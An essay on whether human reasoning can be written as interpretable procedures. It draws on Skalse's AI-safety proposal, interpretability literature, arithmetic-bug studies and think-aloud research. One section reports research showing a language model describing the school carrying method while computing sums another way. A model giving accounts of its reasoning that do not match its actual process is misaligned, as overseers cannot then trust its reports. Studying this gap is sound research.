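# Whether human thinking can be written as understandable procedures, and what counts as explaining one's reasoning

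## The claim and the four questions it raises

People can write down some of their thinking as an *interpretable procedure*, meaning a sequence of steps that a person can read, follow and predict the results of. Long division is the standard example. A teacher lists the steps, a pupil follows them, and anyone who reads the list can work out beforehand what answer it will give. Other thinking is harder to write down. Most people recognise a friend's face at once but can't say how they did it. Most judgement falls somewhere between these two cases, and philosophers, psychologists and programmers have all tried to find out how much of it can be written as an interpretable procedure.

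A rather optimistic answer came from a discussion of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm. In *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Skalse (2023) noted that nobody can read a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, well enough to be sure what it will do. Skalse proposed having the LLM write an ordinary program that people can read, such as a medical expert system, and using that program to produce the answers. People could then trust the program without trusting the LLM, much as they trust a checked proof without trusting the mathematician who wrote it.

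This only works if readable programs exist for the tasks people care about. One commenter doubted it for chess, and Skalse replied with a short argument about human thinking in general, which goes roughly like this:

1. If people can explain their thought process on a problem, or justify their answer to it, then an interpretable program could probably do the problem, or most of it.
2. Quite a lot of human thinking is like that.
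3. Some steps in such a program will have no better backing than "this works well on average". That is all right, provided a reader can understand what the step tells one to do. People give each other advice of this kind constantly, about mazes for example.
4. Nobody could ask for more anyway, because every series of why-questions runs out somewhere, and all knowledge rests in some way on *statistical regularities* (patterns in past cases, of the form "when A, usually B").
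5. So even a large pile of *heuristics*, simple rules that work often enough to be useful but carry no guarantee, is acceptable if each rule makes sense to a reader.

The claim about explaining and justifying is a conjecture about human minds. The remarks on averages and why-questions relax the standard for understanding, so that a program can count as understood even where nobody knows why one of its rules works. Skalse heavily qualifies the conjecture, allowing that competitive programs may need some opaque components in practice, and that a readable program might exist that nobody could find with feasible effort. A single task for which nobody has found a readable program therefore doesn't refute the argument.

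### Four questions about one sum

Suppose someone works out 17 × 6 in their head and says 102. The *existence question* is whether there is an interpretable procedure that does such calculations about as well as a person, using a practicable amount of time and effort. Here the answer is yes, since schools teach one.

The *process question* is whether the person's mind ran that procedure. It may have, or the person may have added 60 and 42, added 17 to 85, or just remembered the answer.

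The *report question* is whether the person can say accurately how they reached the answer. Someone who remembered it may sincerely describe adding 60 and 42. Psychologists use the term *confabulation* for a sincere but inaccurate account of how one reached an answer. Finally, the *justification question* is whether the person can give reasons for the answer that others can check. They can do this by adding up six seventeens on paper, however they reached the answer.

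In these terms, being able to "explain your thought process" means a yes to the report question, and being able to "justify your answer" means a yes to the justification question. Skalse infers a yes to the existence question from either one. This inference doesn't depend on the process question. In a clarification of the proposal, Skalse wrote that the generated program and the model that wrote it could have completely different internal structures. A program could likewise work differently from a brain, just as people accept a pocket calculator that multiplies in a way no human does.

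If a person accurately reports how they think, writing the procedure down ought to give a program that performs as well as they do, because their mind already runs it within the limits of what a mind can compute. If the report is a confabulation, there is no such guarantee, but someone can still run the steps and count the right answers. A made-up method may turn out to be a good one, so evidence that people misdescribe their own thinking weakens the argument without refuting it.

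Justification gives less, because reasons that let others check an answer need not tell anyone how to find it. Skalse's own proposal relies on this gap. The post compares it to the complexity class NP, the set of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In principle, anyone who can check answers can find one by checking every candidate. That procedure is easy to read but hopeless for most problems of interest. For example, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 characters over an alphabet of 30 symbols. The existence question therefore needs the words "at a practicable cost". Without them, a yes on justification would almost automatically give a worthless yes on existence.

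The work needed to write the program matters, as well as the resources needed to run it. Another commenter suspected that hand-written rule systems would break on the edge cases of any interesting task. Skalse had no counterexample, but thought labour was a bigger problem for such systems than performance. IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team four years, and a fleet of LLM programmers could put in far more work than that over a weekend. If labour is the bigger problem, some past attempts to write thinking down failed more for lack of labour than because the thinking couldn't be written down, though this doesn't show which ones.

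### The reason that moved someone and the reason that supports the answer

Philosophers who write about reasons draw distinctions that phrases like "explain your thinking" and "justify your answer" tend to blur. Suppose a juror thinks the accused is guilty. The fingerprints on the safe are a *normative reason* for that verdict, because they support it even if the juror has never heard of them. The man's shifty manner is the *motivating reason*, because it is what actually persuaded the juror. A full causal explanation would also include things nobody would call the juror's reasons, such as a bad night's sleep or the man's resemblance to the juror's uncle. If the foreman asks why and the juror cites the fingerprints, the answer is an excellent justification but a false account of how the juror reached the verdict.

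This juror knows about the fingerprints and believes the defendant is guilty, but the belief doesn't rest on the fingerprints. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reason it rests on the *basing relation*, and they disagree about what it requires. On causal accounts, a belief rests on a reason if the reason produced the belief or sustains it. But a reason can also produce a belief by accident. Suppose a student reads the premise of a proof, drops the book in surprise, and comes to believe the theorem because the book has fallen open at it. The belief doesn't rest on the premise, even though the premise, in a way, caused it.

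Other accounts require the person to *take* the reason as support. For example, on Paul Boghossian's account, which Levy discusses in *Who is a Reasoner?*, inferring a conclusion from a premise means judging the conclusion true because one takes the premise to support it.

Levy thinks that philosophers who tie reasoning to conscious, explicit steps leave too much out, and borrows a case from Susanna Siegel. A diner who normally eats three slices of pepperoni pizza stops after one and concludes that the pizza is yucky. The diner is unknowingly responding to the salt, the greasy look, an association with somebody they dislike, and some moral arguments against meat that have suddenly begun to affect them. Without these influences, the aversion would weaken. The diner couldn't report any of this, but an experimenter could test for these influences, for example by changing the saltiness and seeing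 whether the judgement changes. Motivating reasons can therefore be studied without relying on what people say about them.

Levy proposes that a reasoner is anyone whom others can represent *as if* they were going through an explicit argument. Fourteen-month-old infants may qualify. In an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király that Levy describes, infants watched an adult switch on a light panel with her head, and copied this method only if her hands had been free. The infants couldn't have written out the argument for doing so, but an adult can (she would have used her hands if that worked, so it must take a head). If this reconstruction is fair, a readable procedure can fit what someone does even when that person can't explain it.

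Skalse, however, needs people's ability to explain their reasoning to be good evidence that a readable procedure underlies it, and Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* gives reason to doubt this. Zerilli defends explaining a machine's decision by what it "believes" and "wants", even where the explanation is neither complete nor faithful to the computation. On this view, such an explanation is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, provided it tracks what the system does. People justify their decisions to one another in the same way. Zerilli also classifies systems by how well anyone can understand their workings, and puts humans in the most opaque class, alongside convolutional neural networks. If humans belong there, people routinely explain their decisions with no readable procedure underneath, and their ability to do so is weak evidence for such a procedure.

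Skalse can reply that someone only has to be able to write the procedure from what people say, even if it isn't what produced their decisions. That seems right, but people mostly explain one decision at a time. "I refused the loan because of the late payments" may be a true report and a decent justification, but a program also has to decide about the next applicant, who has late payments and large savings, and the explanation doesn't settle that case.

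### Steps that hide other steps

A clerk who sorts mail by hand can explain the whole job as reading the address, finding the postcode, looking it up on the wall chart, and putting the letter in the slot the chart gives. This explanation is accurate as far as anyone can tell, and the clerk can justify any placement by pointing at the envelope and then the chart. By Skalse's test, this job is about as explainable as any.

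In a program for this task, finding the postcode, looking it up and choosing the slot take a few lines. Reading the address is much harder because it requires vision. The program has to separate ink from paper and from the stamp, join strokes into characters, and interpret the same mark as a 1 in one person's handwriting and a 7 in another's. The clerk does this hundreds of times an hour without knowing how. "Read the address" is a *primitive step*, meaning a step that a description leaves unexplained.

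Every description has primitive steps, since otherwise it would never end. So the argument also depends on the premise that a reported step helps only if the primitive steps in it are understandable. Skalse states this condition for rules of thumb, which are fine "provided that 'X' itself can be understood", but for people's explanations of their own thinking Skalse says only "mostly", which is ambiguous. Mail sorting is three-quarters interpretable if we count steps, but hardly any of it is if we count the computation involved.

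Understanding a step can mean knowing what it should produce or knowing how to produce it. Everybody knows what "read the address" should produce, but hardly anybody could explain how to do it. Another person can follow the instruction knowing only what to produce, because they already have the skill. A machine doesn't, but engineers can use a neural network trained on examples of handwriting for that step, and Skalse is willing to accept some components like that. The resulting program is partly opaque, but the opaque part has a clear job, so people can test it separately against envelopes they have read themselves.

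The commenter who had brought up chess was unsure what it should take for a rule to count as "understood". Perhaps a person must be able to see how the rule could be useful. Or perhaps, if the worry is dangerous AI, a person only has to see enough to be confident that the rule does nothing problematic. An address reader would probably count as understood by either standard. A step such as "see which candidate seems trustworthy" is much more worrying, because nobody can say precisely what its output should be, so nobody knows what to test it against.

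### What it takes to understand a program

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton complains that researchers call their models interpretable without saying what they mean, and he separates three kinds of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method, such as whether one can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. A person can fully understand the training method without understanding the model it produces.

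Simulatability is closest to what "interpretable procedure" means, and it depends on the procedure's size. Lipton concedes that what counts as a reasonable time for a person to work through a procedure is subjective, but human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. If a list of rules is long enough, a person can't simulate it in reasonable time, even if every rule is trivial. Skalse's large pile of heuristics is decomposable by design but may be far too big to simulate.

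A reader can also understand each part of a model and still misunderstand the whole. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu risk by adding up weighted factors. The weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Someone who reads "vaccinated: higher risk" without looking at the rest of the model will understand the words but get the wrong idea. So Skalse's condition that each heuristic be intelligible is too weak by itself, because the reader also has to understand how the heuristics act together.

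Small rule sets avoid much of this trouble, and recent work suggests that LLMs can write useful ones. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built a system called CLIPPER that comes close to Skalse's proposal in miniature. It shows an LLM a sample of labelled cases and asks for a single rule, written as code. It then scores the rule on all the training cases, gives more weight to the cases that the rules so far get wrong, and asks again. The weight of each rule is

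α = ½ log((p + ε) / (q + ε)),

where p is the total weight of the positive cases that the rule picks out, q is the total weight of the negative ones, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To classify a new case, the program adds up the weights of the rules that apply, together with a default, and looks at whether the sum is positive. The LLM plays no part at that stage.

These rules have the form "do X, because on average this works well", with the average written next to each. A reader can see what each rule tests and how much it counts for, but is given no further reason. The rule sets were small, with medians between 4.5 and 13.5 rules depending on the set-up. On seven tables of data on topics such as income and reoffending, with 1,200 training cases, CLIPPER got 22.5% of new cases wrong. A conventional rule learner got 23.4% wrong when limited to samples of the same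 size. The margins were larger on text. Kumar and colleagues credit the LLM's background knowledge for the advantage. But these comparisons are between readable models, and the existence question is about performance near a person's. In the tables, somebody had also already done the perceptual work of turning each case into a row of named facts.

*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia, 2025) addresses some of that missing work. An LLM writes small functions that turn raw data, including images, into numbers, and decision trees (branching series of tests) make predictions from those numbers. The resulting predictors were often competitive with neural networks, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to break down steps like "read the address". But simulatability depends on how many such functions and branches a person can take in.

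Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. They instead explain their decisions after the fact, and the processes they use to explain may be distinct from those they use to decide.

### Can a task have no interpretable program at all?

In a footnote to the argument, Skalse wonders whether it makes sense to say that no interpretable program can do a certain task. The claim sounds meaningful, but Skalse could not state it formally. Skalse also asks whether it would put some things beyond the reach of science, or whether perhaps anything can be made interpretable.

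A giant lookup table shows why the statement is hard to pin down. There are finitely many black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a table could list every image of a handwritten digit next to the right answer. The procedure would be "find the row, read off the digit", which is easy to follow. If readable steps were all that mattered, every finite task would have an interpretable program, and Skalse's "perhaps anything" would be trivially true. But a table of all possible images would have 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, or about 10²³⁶, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Filling in the table would also require someone or something that can already read digits.

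The natural fix is to limit the length of the program, which makes a formal claim possible. Suppose a task gives a yes or no for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations and therefore 2^1,048,576 different tasks. Fewer than 2^1,000,000 programs are shorter than a million bits, so fewer than one in 2^48,576 of these tasks has a program that short. For nearly all of them, the shortest program is about as long as the lookup table.

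Most of those tasks are random noise that no human could do either. A person who learns a skill from a limited number of examples must be exploiting some pattern in them, which supports Skalse. But the pattern may not be compact. Zerilli cites a distinction that David Marr, a theorist of vision, drew in 1977 between phenomena that can be explained by a systematic analysis of the task and phenomena that arise from many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If some human skill is of the second kind, any program for it must be long. This would be hard to show for a particular skill, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task.

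Length is also only a proxy for intelligibility. Rule 110, a scheme for updating a row of black and white cells, fits in a table of eight lines. Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation, so even a reader who can follow every step has no general shortcut for predicting what it will do in the long run.

A workable version of Skalse's puzzling statement must therefore specify which primitive steps the program may use, how long it may be, how long it may run and how well it must perform. "No program of under 500 lines, using only these steps, sorts letters with fewer than 1% errors" is either true or false, however hard it is to prove. It is false if "read the address" is a permitted step, but it may well be true if the program can only compare the brightness of one pixel with another. Even then, reading addresses would not lie outside science, because engineers could still build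 an address reader, measure its errors and write down every number in it. But a clerk couldn't use that description to sort a letter.

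## Subtraction on paper: a taught procedure and its errors

Written subtraction is among the most favourable cases for Skalse. Teachers wrote the procedure down long ago, and apart from reading the digits, its primitive steps are easy to understand, such as comparing two digits, recalling that 15 − 8 is 7, or crossing out a 3 and writing a 2. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) wrote out a standard American version as twelve rules that use five primitive actions, such as adding ten to a digit. A computer can run these rules, so the answer to the existence question is yes.

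The process question is harder because, as with 17 × 6, a right answer reveals little about how a pupil got it. A pupil who works out 305 − 128 by the school procedure sees that 8 is more than 5 and has to borrow. The next digit is 0, so the pupil changes it to 9 and borrows from the 3, which becomes 2. The 5 becomes 15, and the columns give 177.

Wrong answers are more informative. Some pupils always take the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, and get 223. Others change the 0 to 9 but don't borrow from the 3, and get 277.

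| What the pupil does | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the correct procedure | 2 − 1 = 1 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 15 − 8 = 7 | 177 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 223 |
| Changes 0 to 9 without borrowing further | 3 − 1 = 2 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 15 − 8 = 7 | 277 |

### Predicting the wrong digits

In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton took the word *bug* from computer programming to describe errors like these. A bug is a small change to a correct procedure, such as a missing rule. Their program BUGGY and its successor Debuggy used bugs to reproduce pupils' wrong answers digit by digit. This is a demanding test because the same bug must also predict a pupil's answers to other problems. If the pupil who answered 277 has the bug in the table, they should answer 402 − 156 with 346 instead of 246, but get 352 − 128 right.

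Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose arithmetic had seemed random to his teacher for much of the school year. Whenever a column in a long addition came to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and dropped the other digit. In one word problem, he correctly saw that he had to add 2,975 and 1,828, but got 3,191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. Brown and colleagues came to think that pupils are "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedure.

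The boy's answers match this procedure so closely that it probably has something to do with what he was doing. But a list of bugs doesn't explain why pupils have these bugs and not others. Brown and VanLehn tried to explain this with *repair theory*. A pupil who has missed or forgotten part of the procedure sometimes reaches an *impasse*, a step they believe they can't carry out. A computer program would stop there, but the pupil improvises a small *repair*, such as skipping the step, giving up on the problem, or doing the same thing to a neighbouring digit.

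On this theory, the pupil who answers 223 lacks the rule for when to borrow. They try to take 8 from 5, get stuck, and take 5 from 8 instead. Another pupil with the same gap might leave the column blank, or reason that taking eight apples from five leaves none, and write 0. A pupil can reach 277 without a repair. They lack the rule for going on to borrow from the 3, but they can follow the remaining rules without getting stuck.

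The theory generated 33 procedures. Of these, 21 were among the 89 subtraction bugs known by then, one was the correct procedure, and ten were errors nobody had seen yet. In the last, the pupil borrows perfectly, even across zeros, but only does the units column, an error Brown and VanLehn thought too absurd for any pupil to make. The theory missed the other 68 known bugs. An extension raised the number of bugs it could generate to 43, but they rejected it because it would have made the theory too easy to fit to any data. In the theory's favour, researchers had seen only 16 of its bugs when they first tested it in September 1979, and they found several more over the next three months.

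### How many pupils had a consistent bug

*Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) reports the largest set of results, from a study called Southbay. Debuggy looked for a set of bugs that would account for each pupil's test answers, allowing for some *slips*, momentary mistakes such as 7 − 3 = 5. Of 1,013 pupils, 98 made no errors, 198 made only slips, and 340 (34%) had a consistent set of one or more bugs. Debuggy could not analyse the remaining 377 (37%).

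A consistent bug therefore explained the errors of about a third of the pupils, and slightly more pupils had errors that Debuggy couldn't explain. These pupils may still have been following a procedure. VanLehn thinks most of them made too many slips for the program to identify one, although some switched between bugs during the test and some did things that puzzled everybody. On a separate batch of 134 tests, Debuggy failed on 44, whereas human analysts failed on only 11. The analysts could compare a pupil's answers on nearly identical problems, which makes slips easier to spot. But their hopes could also bias their diagnoses. VanLehn admits to hoping for certain bugs that would confirm the theory, and so let the program decide what counted as a bug in the main results.

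The same tests raised a more serious problem for the process reading. Sixty-seven pupils took two closely matched tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between. If a bug is a faulty procedure stored in a pupil's memory, it should still be there the next day. Three pupils made no errors on either day, and 32 made only slips. Of the other 32, only three had the same bugs on both days.

Repair theory can explain some of the rest. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, works through 305 − 109, where the correct answer is 196. A pupil who hasn't learned to borrow from zero gets stuck at the 0. If the pupil skips that step, the answer is 206. If the pupil takes one from the 3 instead and leaves the 0 alone, the answer is 106. A pupil who does one of these on Monday and the other on Tuesday seems to have replaced one bug with another, but the gap in their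 knowledge hasn't changed. On this view, the buggy procedure exists "only in the eye of the observer", and the pupil has an incomplete procedure and a habit of improvising.

The theory predicted switching between repairs before anyone had found it in the data, so this explanation wasn't invented to fit the results. Twelve of the 67 pupils fit the prediction, getting stuck at the same places on both days but making different repairs. Another 13 had impasses that came and went, although the theory implies that impasses should persist over so short a time. VanLehn counts those 13 as unexplained, along with four pupils whose errors nobody could analyse. Scott (1995) reports that Payne and Squibb later also found pupils who showed evidence of particular bugs, but not consistently, and mentions interactions between several bugs as a possible explanation.

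Brown and VanLehn list the repairs a pupil might improvise, but deliberately leave out how the pupil chooses one. "Choose a repair" is therefore a rather large primitive step, because it determines which wrong answer the pupil writes down. The correct method doesn't need this step, so the omission doesn't affect the existence question. But a program that subtracts *as this pupil does* would have to specify how the pupil chooses.

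### When two procedures leave the same marks

Even if a procedure matches a pupil's work perfectly, the pupil may be using a different one. Suppose a problem requires borrowing across several zeros, as in 5,003 − 86. One way is to treat each zero as a new borrowing problem. To borrow from a zero, the pupil first makes it a ten by borrowing from the digit to its left, then takes one away. If that digit is also a zero, the pupil does the same there. This method requires the pupil to keep track of several unfinished borrowings at once.

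Alternatively, the pupil can sweep left, turning every zero into a ten until they reach the 5, and then sweep back to the right, taking one from each digit. This takes only two simple loops and no stack of unfinished tasks. VanLehn shows that both procedures produce the same marks on the page in the same order. They differ only in what the pupil has to remember.

VanLehn prefers the version with unfinished tasks, but his reasons are indirect and concern how pupils learn from a sequence of lessons. He may be right, though the process question then depends on a theory of learning, even in a task where people write down most of their intermediate steps.

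VanLehn argues that pupils mostly work the procedure out from examples, and that the teacher's words mainly help them see what to generalise. One piece of evidence is a bug in which the pupil always borrows from the leftmost column. For 365 − 109, such a pupil takes one from the 3 instead of the 6 and gets 166 instead of 256. Every subtraction curriculum VanLehn knew of introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the correct column to borrow from is also the leftmost one, so a pupil who generalises from those examples can easily pick the wrong rule.

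The rule "Always borrow from the tens column" would fit the two-column examples equally well, but VanLehn had never heard of a pupil who followed it. Pupils apparently find some generalisations more natural than others, and nobody teaches them which to prefer. VanLehn accepts that children sometimes grasp a step without an example, and doesn't claim that induction describes all learning. But if the inductive account is broadly right, the procedure a pupil uses has a different origin from the one in the textbook, and a pupil could recite the textbook's procedure while using another.

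### A shortcut that children used before they could report it

The subtraction researchers inferred procedures from written answers. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, studied whether children can report their own methods. They measured each child's method on every problem in two ways, one of which didn't rely on what the child said.

The problems had the form A + B − B, for example 18 + 24 − 24. A child can add and then subtract, which is slow, or notice that the last two numbers cancel and say "18". *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes how the researchers tested 39 German second graders and followed the 31 who didn't use the shortcut in the first session. The children came once a week for eight weeks. The researchers filmed them, timed each answer, and asked after each problem how the child had solved it.

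If a child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said they hadn't added or subtracted, the researchers counted this as using the shortcut. If the child was just as fast and showed no sign of calculating, but said they *had* done the sums, they counted it as using the shortcut unconsciously. They reasoned that children of this age can't do both calculations in four seconds.

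Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they first reported using it. Their average time fell abruptly, from 12 seconds on the three problems before the first unconscious use to under 3 seconds on the problem where it occurred. Some children got only A + B − B problems in half of the sessions. They used the shortcut unconsciously on 80% of the last three problems before they first reported using it, compared with 9% of problems in the experiment as a whole. They also applied it to new problems more often than the other children did, including problems like A + B + B, where it gives the wrong answer.

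For a short time, then, the children had *tacit knowledge* of the shortcut, meaning they could use it but couldn't state it. Their reports of having added and subtracted look like confabulations. They described the method they had used until recently, which was a sensible guess but no longer correct.

Siegler's later work suggests another way to read the reports. Siegler and Araya built a computer model of the discovery in which the shortcut at first interrupts the ordinary calculation, then interrupts it earlier as the model gets more practice. The model can describe a method only after using it enough. If children work like this, a child who said "I added them" might well have started adding, and the report would be incomplete rather than invented. The four-second limit can't distinguish incomplete reports from invented ones, but both leave out the step that produced the answer.

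This helps Skalse in one respect. "If you add a number and then take it away, the answer is the number you started with" is a readable rule, and the children were using it before they could state it. But the study undermines the assumption that a child who says they added actually did.

### A language model that described carrying the one

Researchers found a similar mismatch in a language model, whose internal activity they could examine directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, added 36 and 59. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other determined the final digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

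When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The explanation is correct, and anyone can use it to check the answer, but it doesn't describe the computation that the researchers found. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do addition in a way that suited its own workings. Nothing in that training would force the model's explanation to match its computation.

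The researchers traced only a simplified substitute for the network, and they estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they checked parts of their account by altering the model's internal activity and seeing whether its output changed as expected, which nobody could do with the second graders. The result also concerns one small model answering without written working, and a model that writes out the columns first may use them to reach its answer.

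Errors might not have revealed the mismatch either. A child who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 gets 85. If the model's estimate had been 88 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would also have been 85. Anyone who saw only that answer and the model's explanation would naturally attribute the error to a forgotten carry, even though the model's process involved no carrying.

Turned into a program, the model's explanation would still add correctly, because it covers every sum, unlike the reason for refusing one particular loan.

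## The Game of 24: thinking aloud while solving a puzzle

The second graders and the language model described their methods only after they had an answer. Psychologists can also ask people to *think aloud*, or say whatever goes through their minds while they work. The transcript is called a *protocol*, and in *protocol analysis* researchers try to infer from it the procedure the person followed. If they succeed, they have an interpretable procedure that anyone can run and compare with what the person said.

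### Rules for a letter puzzle

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who did much of the early work, used puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which every letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The experimenter told solvers to say whatever was on their minds, however trivial, and asked them to talk if they fell silent. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) reproduces the start of one session. The solver, known as Subject 3, notes that both D's are 5 and "therefore, T is zero". Subject 3 looks for another T, doesn't find one, mentions the A's, L's and R's, and turns to the second column from the right, where two L's and the carried 1 make R, so R must be odd.

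Newell had already analysed this session and written rules for it. In simplified form, four of them are:

1. When you know a letter's value, find a column with that letter and work out what you can.
2. When you have worked out a digit for a letter, check that the digit is allowed.
3. When you need the values of several letters, pick one.
4. When you want the value of a particular letter, find a column with that letter and work out what you can.

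Starting from D = 5, these rules give T = 0, move on to R and conclude that R is odd, in the same order as Subject 3. Subject 3 then goes over the same column again, and reproducing that would take further rules. The rules also include a primitive step, "pick one", and none of the four explains why Subject 3 picks R and not A.

With enough rules, researchers can cover nearly everything a person says. *Rule Acquisition Events in the Discovery of Problem Solving Strategies* (VanLehn, 1989) accounted for 96% of the lines in another protocol, from a woman who spent 90 minutes on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a pile of discs must be moved from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. But VanLehn chose her protocol partly because it was unusually clear, and he fitted the rules to the same lines they were meant to explain. The protocol also left much open about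 how she learned, since at least four computer models that learned in extremely different ways could reproduce some or all of her changes of strategy.

The answers alone would show even less. Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, point out that there are 362,880 ways to assign the nine remaining digits in DONALD + GERALD. Trying them all at five a minute would take more than a month, yet many people finish within ten minutes. They also fill in the letters in roughly the same order. Simon and Newell explain this by a heuristic of working on the column that leaves the fewest possibilities open. But the order largely follows from the puzzle itself, because a solver can work out the first six letters without guessing. As with the marks on paper for 5,003 − 86, people could produce the same sequence with different rules in mind. A researcher can sometimes tell those rules apart by what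 people say between the answers.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

All this assumes that people can say what they are thinking without changing it. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out a theory of when they can. People hold the few things they are attending to in a short-term store, often called working memory, and can say them aloud. If a thought is already in words, saying it takes almost no effort. If it is an image, they have to find words for it, which may slow their thinking but shouldn't change its course.

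People can't report what never enters their working memory. When adults add 3 and 4, they retrieve the 7 from long-term memory and have no intermediate steps to report. Similarly, when they recognise a face, they can report only the result. When they multiply 17 by 45, they may hold 315 (7 × 45) in mind on the way to 765, and can say so. With practice, people can lose the ability to report a step that they could report as beginners.

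Asking people to explain their moves differs from asking them to think aloud, because they may have to produce reasons they didn't have. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Gagné and Smith in which people who had to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi made fewer moves than people who didn't, and did better on a harder version afterwards. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, people who stated their reasons silently improved just as much, so the benefit came from looking for reasons, not from talking. An interviewer who keeps asking "why did you do that?" may therefore get a procedure the person wasn't using, though possibly a better one.

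Later evidence mostly supports the distinction. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies comparing people who talked with people who worked silently. They found no evidence that plain thinking aloud changes performance, but instructions to describe or explain one's thinking did change it, generally for the better. Ericsson was testing his own theory, and an average over many tasks can hide an effect on some of them, so a silent group is still worth including in each new experiment.

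### Nearly 5,000 recorded attempts

In the Game of 24, players get four numbers and have to make 24 from them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once. It is easy to write an understandable procedure that solves the puzzle. Four numbers can be combined in at most 3,888 ways (36 first steps, then 18, then 6), so a short, readable program can try them all in a fraction of a second. Simon and Newell estimated from protocols that a person gets through about ten states of a problem per minute. At that rate, 3,888 attempts would take six and a half hours, so anyone who solves the puzzle in three minutes must be choosing what to try.

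To see how people choose, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recruited 700 people online and asked 640 of them to think aloud, with the other 60 as controls. Each person had ten puzzles, from easy to hard, and up to three minutes for each. Every 20 seconds, software checked whether the think-aloud participants were speaking enough and prompted them to say more if they weren't.

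This produced 6,400 recordings. The researchers discarded 1,240 because they contained nothing relevant to the puzzle, and another 174 because at least half of the speaker's recordings were unusable. After a few technical exclusions, they had 4,947 attempts by 541 people. They say this is probably the largest think-aloud experiment ever run.

Talking seems to have made people slightly slower and perhaps slightly less successful:

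| | Thinking aloud | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 49% | 53% |
| Average time | 125.1 seconds | 117.7 seconds |

The difference between these solve rates, which are for the same puzzles, narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.067), while the difference in time met it (p = 0.008). Talking may well have lowered accuracy slightly, then. But if it had also changed people's method, some puzzles would be expected to become relatively harder and others easier, and Wurgaft and colleagues found no sign of that. Solve rates for individual puzzles correlated at 0.79 between talkers and controls, about as well as between two groups of talkers (0.83).

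The researchers then turned each transcript into a *search graph*. Each point in the graph is a set of numbers the player could have at some stage, and each line is an operation that leads from one set to another. If someone with 4, 7, 8 and 8 says "eight plus eight is sixteen", the graph gets a line from {4, 7, 8, 8} to {4, 7, 16}. If the player instead names a *subgoal*, something that would be useful to reach, such as 4 × 6, the graph gets a line running backwards from 24 to {4, 6}.

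Newell had wanted to automate this kind of work since his study of Subject 3, and language models now make it feasible. Two researchers coded 50 transcripts by hand, which took them an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes each. At that pace, all 4,947 transcripts would have taken one person 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, coded them in under two hours for $74. Other researchers have used language models to analyze people's spoken thoughts and find models of how they choose between gambles.

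To measure agreement, Wurgaft and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn one coder's graph into another's, relative to the size of the graphs. All seven language models tested agreed with the two humans significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, although the ranges overlapped substantially for the best three. Even when human and model graphs differed a lot, they tended to share the path to the solution. This is weaker evidence of agreement because the coders had been given the player's submitted answer as well as the transcript. A coder who knows that a player entered 4 × (7 − 8/8) can draw the path to that solution even if the player hardly mentioned it.

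### Where people looked

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the players' searches with those of a program that made random legal moves, and found that the players were much more likely to follow the same short sequences as one another. The players mostly tried addition, multiplication and subtraction, and tried division much less often than any of these.

This hurt them on the 29 puzzles that can't be solved without division. They solved only 20% of these, compared with 59% of the rest. According to the graphs, 47% of those who failed such a puzzle never tried division. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that people often fail because they don't consider the right operation. That seems fair for nearly half the failures, but in the rest people considered division and still didn't find the answer.

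Only 445 attempts (9%) contained a subgoal, and 58% of people never set one. The subgoals were usually products, which makes sense because 24 has only four pairs of whole-number factors: 1 × 24, 2 × 12, 3 × 8 and 4 × 6. People solved 65% of puzzles when they set one subgoal, 53% when they set none and 47% when they set several. The difference between setting none and setting several wasn't significant.

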